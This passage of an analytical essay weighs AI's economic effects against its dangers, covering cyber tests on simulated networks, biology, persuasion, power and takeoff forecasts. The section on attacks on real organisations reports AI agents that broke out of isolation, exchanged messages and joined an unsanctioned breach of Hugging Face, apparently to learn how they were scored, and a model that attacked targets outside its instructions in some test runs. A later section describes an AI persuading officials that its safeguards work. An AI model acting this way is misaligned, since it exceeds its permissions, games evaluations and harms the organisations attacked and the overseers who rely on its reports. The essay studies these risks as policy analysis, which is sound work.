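| Falls to a twentieth | −49% | −82% |

Doing an unlimited amount of one task adds little to the economy's output, but losing most of one task is disastrous, because doing more of the others can't make up for the loss. Very fast growth therefore requires AI to take over most tasks, but AI may be able to cause serious harm by disabling only one.

Even serious harm might barely affect the growth figures. If output fell by half for a week, the year's output would be about 1% lower (0.5 ÷ 52), and firms would make up some of the loss later. The theft of military secrets might not reduce output at all.

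The table overstates the danger in some ways. Hospitals have generators and banks keep backup records, so a broken link often causes a delay rather than a collapse. An attack can also fail at any of its steps. If it takes five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. An AI that makes one step certain raises this only to about 6%, but an AI that raises the chance of success at every step to 90% raises it to about 59%.

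Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. However, attempts on the same target are rarely independent, and each one may alert the defenders.

Defenders can also use AI to search their own networks for flaws before attackers do, and they have the advantage of knowing those networks. But they then have to repair what they find, which may mean replacing old systems, retraining staff and waiting for a budget. The slow adoption that keeps growth modest therefore slows defence too, while criminals can use AI without waiting for approval.

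### Tests on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and a later version in six of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

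If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need 96.3% reliability at each step to finish 30% of attempts, and 98.4% to finish 60%. At 90% reliability, it would finish only about one attempt in 30. Small gains in reliability at each step can therefore greatly increase the share of attempts a model finishes.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder test, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate of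 78% would succeed in 12 out of 12 runs about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's result doesn't prove perfect reliability.

The cost and time required are also falling fast. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and $168 and 15.4 hours for its successor, which OpenAI released within three months.

The test left out much of what stops real attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though they still had no login credentials. The network was small, had no real users and lacked some protections that companies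 use.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, a British government agency, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The results are therefore more worrying for a small firm with old systems and nobody on duty at night than for a large bank.

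On 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber security, the highest danger level in its safety framework. It had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only seven months earlier. OpenAI sets the thresholds and judges its own models, so its rating is not independent. But OpenAI also limited what it could sell by making the public version of Astra refuse advanced cyber requests, and AISI's independent tests are consistent with the rating.

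### Attacks on real organisations

In 2026, AI agents also attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber security evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later paused part of its model training for two weeks.

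At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also cites an incident during AISI's own testing and a Reuters report about a Meta model.

For that study, AISI gave GPT-6 Astra an ordinary cyber evaluation in an environment simulated by another language model, so no real system was at risk. With the usual blocking software switched off, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. The model may behave differently in a real network, but similar behaviour occurred outside simulations in the earlier incidents.

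Well-documented cases of criminals using AI to do serious damage are harder to find. Engadget mentions in passing that an AI-powered hack took down some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days, but this is weak evidence of how much the AI contributed.

### Biology

Jones (2025) worries about biology for a different reason. In the talk *AI and Economic Growth*, he imagined a future AI, available to anyone for $20 a month, that could design an extremely lethal virus. He argued that nuclear weapons were manageable because only two groups of people needed monitoring, but that if eight billion people each had such a weapon, somebody would probably use it.

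The best experimental evidence is more reassuring, but it is out of date. The one randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work involved 153 people and found no significant benefit. It used models from mid-2025, when METR's longest time horizon was roughly two hours. By March 2026 it was at least 16 hours. That measure covers software, though, and AI's help with laboratory work may have improved much less, because a novice still has to carry out by hand whatever the model explains.

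A trial of this size could also miss a useful benefit. If the two groups were the same size and half of one group succeeded at a task, the other group's success rate would have to differ by about 16 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial probably would not have detected an improvement from 50% to 60%. A trial of novices is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who need less basic help but might make better use of advanced advice.

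An attacker would need materials, equipment and a way to avoid discovery, as well as knowledge. This makes Jones's scenario less likely than his image of a button suggests, but the trial can't rule it out for current or future models. Google DeepMind's new institute still lists biological risk among its current concerns, alongside cyber security (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

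### The cost of a risk

GDP doesn't reflect a danger until it causes harm, although people would pay a great deal to avoid it. Jones uses the official value of a life, about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $90,000). If the risk were spread over 20 years, removing it would be worth roughly 5% of GDP every year.

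For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a pandemic that killed 0.3% of people. The calculation means that a fairly small risk of catastrophe could outweigh the economic gains in a forecast of modest growth. It doesn't establish that the risk from AI is close to 1%, and it leaves out how much any given spending would reduce that risk.

Jones also asks what one-time risk of human extinction people should accept to raise annual growth from 2% to 10%. The answer depends heavily on γ, the measure of diminishing returns to consumption used in the interest-rate formula.

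| Assumption | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 2% |
| γ = 3 | 0.5% |
| γ = 3, and AI also halves death rates | 25% |

The last figure is so much higher because people would be exchanging one risk of death for another, not risking their lives for more consumption. Jones calls this a toy model. It assumes that everyone is alike, but an old person with heart disease and a healthy child would have very different reasons to take the chance.

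If AGI brought no economic boom, people would have less to gain, so they should accept less risk than the table suggests. The exception would be an AI that greatly lengthened lives without raising growth.

### Why mathematical discoveries don't raise GDP

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* describes them as hundreds of solutions to unsolved problems and partial progress on others. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI said results without them could contain errors.

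On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The work took about six weeks. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said he had steered the research towards a promising approach and credited Claude with rapid progress near the end. Claude therefore worked with an expert rather than choosing and solving the problem alone.

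The proof is now very likely to be correct. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the proof and the formal statement of what it proves. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the standard Lean version of the hypothesis. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that such checkers are unlikely to all share a bug. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

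Understanding the proof is taking longer. The original code ran to 17 million lines, but within five days Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still depends on 13 statements that it does not fully prove. On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, released a six-page explanation of the main logic, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its million-dollar prize only after a proof has been published, mathematicians generally accept it and at least two years have passed.

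A result of this importance has no visible effect on GDP, partly because statisticians usually value research at what it cost, not at what it is worth. If Claude did in six weeks what would have taken people decades, the national accounts would include six weeks of Alpöge's pay and the cost of some computing. Even the prize would be only about a thirty-millionth of annual US output.

The proof also has few immediate uses. Mathematicians had already derived many results by assuming the hypothesis was true, so people could use them before November. The proof makes those results certain, which matters a great deal to mathematicians but doesn't make factories more productive.

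The same could be true for some time of AI research in other fields, where testing a result takes longer than checking a Lean proof and a company then has to manufacture and sell the product. Even in purely theoretical work, people still have to do some of the steps. Jones says that OpenAI's o1 Pro solved an economic model in five minutes that had taken him a couple of hours, but that AI had not yet learned to ask the right questions. He thinks it may learn to within about five years.

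However, ideas differ from most goods because any number of people can use them at once. If AI found a much better battery, every manufacturer could eventually use the same design, and the benefits would appear in GDP. The mathematical results are good evidence that AI can make discoveries, but little evidence about how soon that will happen.

### Persuasion

AI has also become very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint by researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are especially strong evidence because they show that AI changed what people did, not only what they told a researcher.

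The effect this would have on an election is much less clear. A party trailing by 100,000 votes among 10 million voters has to win over slightly more than 50,000 of its opponent's supporters. If a canvasser wins over one in every 100 people, the party needs about 5 million conversations, or 250,000 working days at 20 conversations a day. An AI three times as effective would need about 1.7 million conversations and could hold them all within a week.

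But 1.7 million people would have to agree to talk to it, whereas people in an experiment have already agreed to take part. A vote may also be harder to change than a decision to donate. The other party could use AI as well, so the two campaigns might largely cancel out. A company whose chatbot already talks to hundreds of millions of people would have less trouble getting their attention. If it trained the chatbot to favour one party slightly, users might not notice, and the opposing party would have no comparable way to reply.

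Experiments have so far shown that AI can persuade people in individual conversations. Its effect on elections is still a projection, and neither effect would show up in GDP.

### Power without cooperation

Altman's concern that capital may no longer need labour also applies to political power. Rulers need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the parliament. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could remove this limit on repression, because machines would carry out orders that people refuse.

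AI that does only cognitive work could remove part of that limit. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989, about one for every 180 inhabitants. AI could do much of the reading, listening and filing with a far smaller staff. This would not require an economic boom and might barely change GDP. But a government would still need people to make arrests and guard prisons until machines could do physical work too.

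The argument also has an economic version. A government that depends on its citizens' work for tax revenue has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from data centres, it would have less reason to do so. This version requires a very large shift of income from workers to owners of machines, so it doesn't fit a future in which the economy changes little.

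Nobody has shown that AI can keep a government in power without popular cooperation, but AI has already concentrated power on a smaller scale. OpenAI limits Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, so a private company decides who may use an ability it rates as critical.

That restriction is sensible if Jones is right about the risk of giving everyone dangerous abilities, but it also gives more power to the people who control access. As AI becomes more dangerous, it will be harder to prevent misuse without giving a few companies or governments a large advantage over everyone else.

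### From test scores to power

AI as Normal Technology distinguishes between capability and power, and this distinction is a good reply to the more dramatic of these projections. A system has power only if someone deploys it, pays for it and gives it access or authority. The table compares each projected effect with the closest result so far.

| Projected effect | Closest result so far | What else it would require |
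|---|---|---|
| Shutting down a bank or power grid | Control of a simulated network that nobody was defending | Getting in, evading a security team and defeating backups |
| A novice making a biological weapon | No significant benefit from models of mid-2025 | Materials, equipment and practical skill |
| Faster growth through science | Proofs in pure mathematics | Experiments, factories and customers |
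| Deciding an election | More persuasive than experts in experiments | Voters' attention and a weaker response from opponents |
| Ruling without popular cooperation | None | Machines that can police, supply and repair |

The reply is most convincing for science and government, because courts, armies and hospitals can refuse to give AI authority and most of them change slowly. The reply is also fairly convincing for biology, where the physical steps remain difficult.

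It is much less convincing for cyber security. A typical run of the attack in AISI's test cost a few hundred dollars at most, and the attacker needed no factory or official approval. Mathur notes that real attackers would still have to get past security staff and the safeguards on public models. But those safeguards don't protect against a company's own agents during testing, or against someone who steals a model. OpenAI's agents did real harm at Hugging Face, although nobody had decided to deploy them there or given them permission to enter.

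Institutions may also grant AI authority faster when they feel threatened. An army that expects its enemy to use AI may not wait for good evidence that it works, whereas a hospital can wait years. Rivalry could therefore put AI in charge of weapons or network defence well before ordinary firms have reorganised around it, and while economic growth is still close to 2%.

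## Whether growth figures would give warning

Governments watch GDP closely, so if growth will speed up well before AI becomes dangerous, they can wait for the figures before taking costly precautions. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether it will, as part of a debate on "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

### Christiano's four-year doubling

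Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the best-known test in a 2018 post called *Takeoff Speeds*. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, but it means growth averaging 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), faster than China grew in its best years. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling would come without an earlier four-year doubling. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

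He argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier, and that the slightly worse AI would affect the world nearly as much. Growth should therefore surge before the most powerful systems exist, provided that people put the weaker ones to use quickly.

Yudkowsky, who debated Christiano, rejects the claim about effects. He points out that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of people's effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies try to make every model as useful as they can. Customers already spend heavily on models that fall short of AGI, which supports Christiano's view. His assumption that AI will be adopted quickly is more doubtful, because most firms have barely begun to reorganise around it.

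Even if Christiano is right, the warning could be short. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* considers a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people and its output triples every year. The table shows this case, with human output fixed at 100.

| End of year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
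| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles over the first four years and then doubles in the fifth, so this case is on the borderline between a slow and a fast takeoff. Growth looks normal in the first year. Growth of 7% in the second year would be hard to miss, but only two years would then remain before the year in which output doubles, and statisticians need months to publish and revise their figures.

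AI revenue is currently about a thousandth of world output. If AI's contribution to output started at that level and tripled every year, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, 1.8 in the third and 5 in the fourth. World growth would not clearly leave its usual range until about 2030. Revenue is only a rough guide to AI's contribution, because customers may gain much more than they pay.

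A near date for AGI also makes a slow takeoff less likely. Suppose world output first doubled within a year in 2029. In a slow takeoff, output would already have doubled over the four years from the start of 2025 to the end of 2028. If growth was about 3% in both 2025 and 2026, output would have to grow by 37% in both 2027 and 2028. So if AI does transform production by 2029, GDP may not give much warning.

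Tom Davidson's forecast has a similar implication. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. With Cunningham's 20-year half-life for adoption, less than a tenth of the potential gain would reach GDP in those three years.

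### Kokotajlo's point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued against relying on growth figures. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come when a dangerous system finishes training, or years earlier, and people would probably lose their influence gradually.

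Kokotajlo argues that faster growth and a point of no return would both result from AI's abilities, but perhaps from different abilities and after different delays. Unless there is some reason for the abilities to arrive together and the delays to match, growth could accelerate years before or after the point of no return, and he doesn't claim to know which.

The evidence on adoption supports the premise that gains in AI ability raise economic growth after a delay. Building data centres can raise GDP sooner, but it had little effect on US GDP in 2025.

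The premise that the abilities differ is harder to test. Kokotajlo suggests that they could differ because of cost. An AI that cost $1 million a day to run might be worth the money to a political faction that needed a brilliant strategist, but it would be too expensive to replace office workers. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market. An AI might not need to seize power openly if it could persuade officials that its safeguards worked and that its critics were paranoid.

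These examples leave out what an AI would need after taking control. If robots could not yet do physical work, it would still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Some of the abilities it would need to keep control would therefore also raise economic output. It has also become harder to persuade officials to ignore the critics. In 2020 Kokotajlo described those critics as a tiny group who wrote blog posts, but by September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development.

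Kokotajlo also considers the objection that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so its economic effects should come first. He replies that faster growth requires AI to take over an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that AI that can do that much could plausibly cause at least one catastrophe. Jones's work on bottlenecks strengthens this reply. If the tasks machines can't yet do hold growth back until machines do nearly everything, AI will have acquired many dangerous abilities by the time growth accelerates.

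Kokotajlo's historical example in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* is European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay argued that growth was already high by historical standards. Kokotajlo replied that he had chosen 1700 because growth first began to look unusual then, and that the point of no return had already passed.

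Estimates of output that far back are unreliable. Disease also contributed heavily to the conquest of the Americas, so the example probably exaggerates what a technological lead can achieve alone. But it is good evidence that power can shift from one continent to another while the world economy grows slowly.

### The evidence from 2026

Laboratories use their strongest systems before they sell them, which supports Kokotajlo's view. For example, nobody could have inferred from sales what OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model could do. Astra's full cyber capabilities are not on general sale either, and Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a planned release after safety tests. The most dangerous abilities may therefore bring in the least revenue. However, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap between having a capability and selling it may be only months.

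The rise in revenue and investment supports Christiano's view, because it shows that imperfect AI can be very valuable before AGI exists. It is also compatible with Kokotajlo's essay. In one of his scenarios, weaker AI is extremely profitable and everyone is alarmed, but deployment takes years and the point of no return comes before growth accelerates. Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better signal than GDP.

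Ordinary GDP growth in 2026 favours neither Christiano's view nor Kokotajlo's. Christiano expects growth to surge before the most powerful AI arrives, but not as soon as AI becomes useful. Kokotajlo thinks the surge could come at almost any stage.

The security incidents are more informative. They support Christiano's expectation that strange and alarming things would happen before the most powerful systems arrived. But they happened without any visible change in growth, which is consistent with Kokotajlo's argument.

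Kokotajlo proposed replacing the GDP test with five conditions that make a takeoff slow in the ways that matter: smaller failures to learn from, variety among AI systems, wide awareness of the risk, several competing developers, and a world that is already changing in strange ways. Most of these describe 2026 fairly well. Variety is doubtful, because many copies of a few models handle much of the work given to AI and could share the same faults. So 2026 could be part of a slow takeoff by his definition even if Christiano's four-year doubling never happens.

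### Measures that could move before GDP

| Measure | What an early change would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability on long tasks | AI can finish substantial work with little supervision | Whether firms are ready to use it |
| Speed of AI research | More capable models may arrive sooner | Whether the acceleration will last or spread to other work |
| Security incidents | Dangerous abilities, weak controls or both | How common such failures are |
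| Pay in exposed jobs | AI is competing with people who still have jobs | That AI caused the change, without a comparison group |
| Cooperation between AI agents | AI may be able to replace whole teams | How soon firms will reorganise |

Reliability is most informative when companies measure it on their own work. If the length of tasks that AI can complete at OpenAI with 80% success rose from about 16 minutes to a full working day, that would be strong evidence that AI could soon do much more without supervision. A similar rise on METR's tidier tests would be weaker evidence.

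The speed of AI research could give the earliest warning, because faster research comes before better models, but it is also the hardest measure for outsiders to check. Even METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, could not publish much of its evidence. Regular studies using the same method at several laboratories would be more useful than one detailed report.

Security incidents are the most direct evidence of danger, but the number recorded depends on who looks for them and who reports them. It could rise because AI has become more dangerous or because companies are testing it more thoroughly, and it could fall because of better safeguards or more secrecy. Still, one severe incident can prove that a failure is possible, even if the trend doesn't change.

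If wages fall before employment does, as Imas expects, average pay could hide the change. Suppose a firm has five junior employees on $50,000 and five senior ones on $100,000. It dismisses three juniors and cuts senior pay by 10%. Average pay rises from $75,000 to about $78,600, although nobody got a raise. Statisticians would have to follow the same people over time, including those who lose their jobs, to detect the losses.

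Imas and colleagues also want researchers to track how well AI agents work together, which most benchmarks don't measure. Firms stop growing when the difficulty of coordinating more people outweighs the benefit of having them. If AI agents coordinated much better than people, far larger firms could become profitable and markets could change quickly. The attack on Hugging Face, which hundreds of agents joined, was an unwelcome sign of progress, but running a company is much harder than cooperating in an attack.

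### What people conclude for policy

Amodei wants the industry to slow the release of frontier models but not to pause it. Constantin reported that Legg has called this idea "worth considering". Some laboratory employees are more alarmed, including Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. The argument for slowing down now depends on dangerous systems arriving soon, because a delay today would achieve little if they were decades away. It also depends on competitors slowing down, but not on a large economic shock.

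Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example through better network defences, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These measures would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2060, and whether growth was 2% or 20%. But resilience only works against harm that people can recover from, so it would not help after Kokotajlo's point of no return.

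In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge 11 policies by their effects on welfare and people's agency, their feasibility, and how well they would hold up across different futures. The institute states that its essays are not Google's official view. A Google DeepMind research paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures for situations ranging from a mild shock to an economy that no longer needs labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. The paper's assessment used an automated, multi-agent method, so it is weaker evidence than trials of the policies.

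A negative income tax pays people whose income is below a threshold. Suppose the government guarantees $12,000 a year and reduces the payment by 40 cents for each dollar earned:

payment = $12,000 − 0.4 × earnings

Someone with no earnings would receive $12,000, someone earning $20,000 would receive $4,000, and payments would stop at $30,000. Such a tax could start small and would automatically pay out more if wages fell, so it doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon or causing a large shock. But a translator whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would get nothing. If AI first cuts the pay of well-paid professionals, this version would miss many of the people affected. A large shock would also raise its cost while reducing revenue from taxes on wages.

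Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* bases its proposals on the size of the employment shock. In a 10% scenario, its priority would be expanding unemployment insurance, with extra support for the worst-hit sectors and for basic needs. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, governments might need basic income, public investment funds or ways of giving people shares in companies. Anthropic would support rules on how fast firms replace workers, but only if disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt. The rules would have to cover every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others.

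Those rules are separate from Amodei's call to slow frontier releases. A company could delay a dangerous model while other firms used older models to replace workers. Governments could also protect jobs while laboratories built more powerful systems in private.

President Trump has refused to slow American AI development. In September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported, and days later he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. A government that fears losing to China may see a near date for AGI as a reason to go faster. But to refuse to slow down, it has to believe either that it can manage the dangers or that slowing down on its own would be worse.

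| Policy | Depends on a near date? | Depends on a large economic shock? |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing frontier releases now | Yes | No |
| Resilience | No | No |
| A modest negative income tax | No | No |
| Rules on how fast firms replace workers | No | Yes |
| Refusing to slow down | No | No |

Governments could reasonably use economic figures to trigger more income support, since they can pay people late if the figures come late. Wages would probably be a better trigger than GDP or unemployment. But if a model is dangerous before it is widely used, a rule that restricts it based on any of these figures may take effect only after the model has caused harm.
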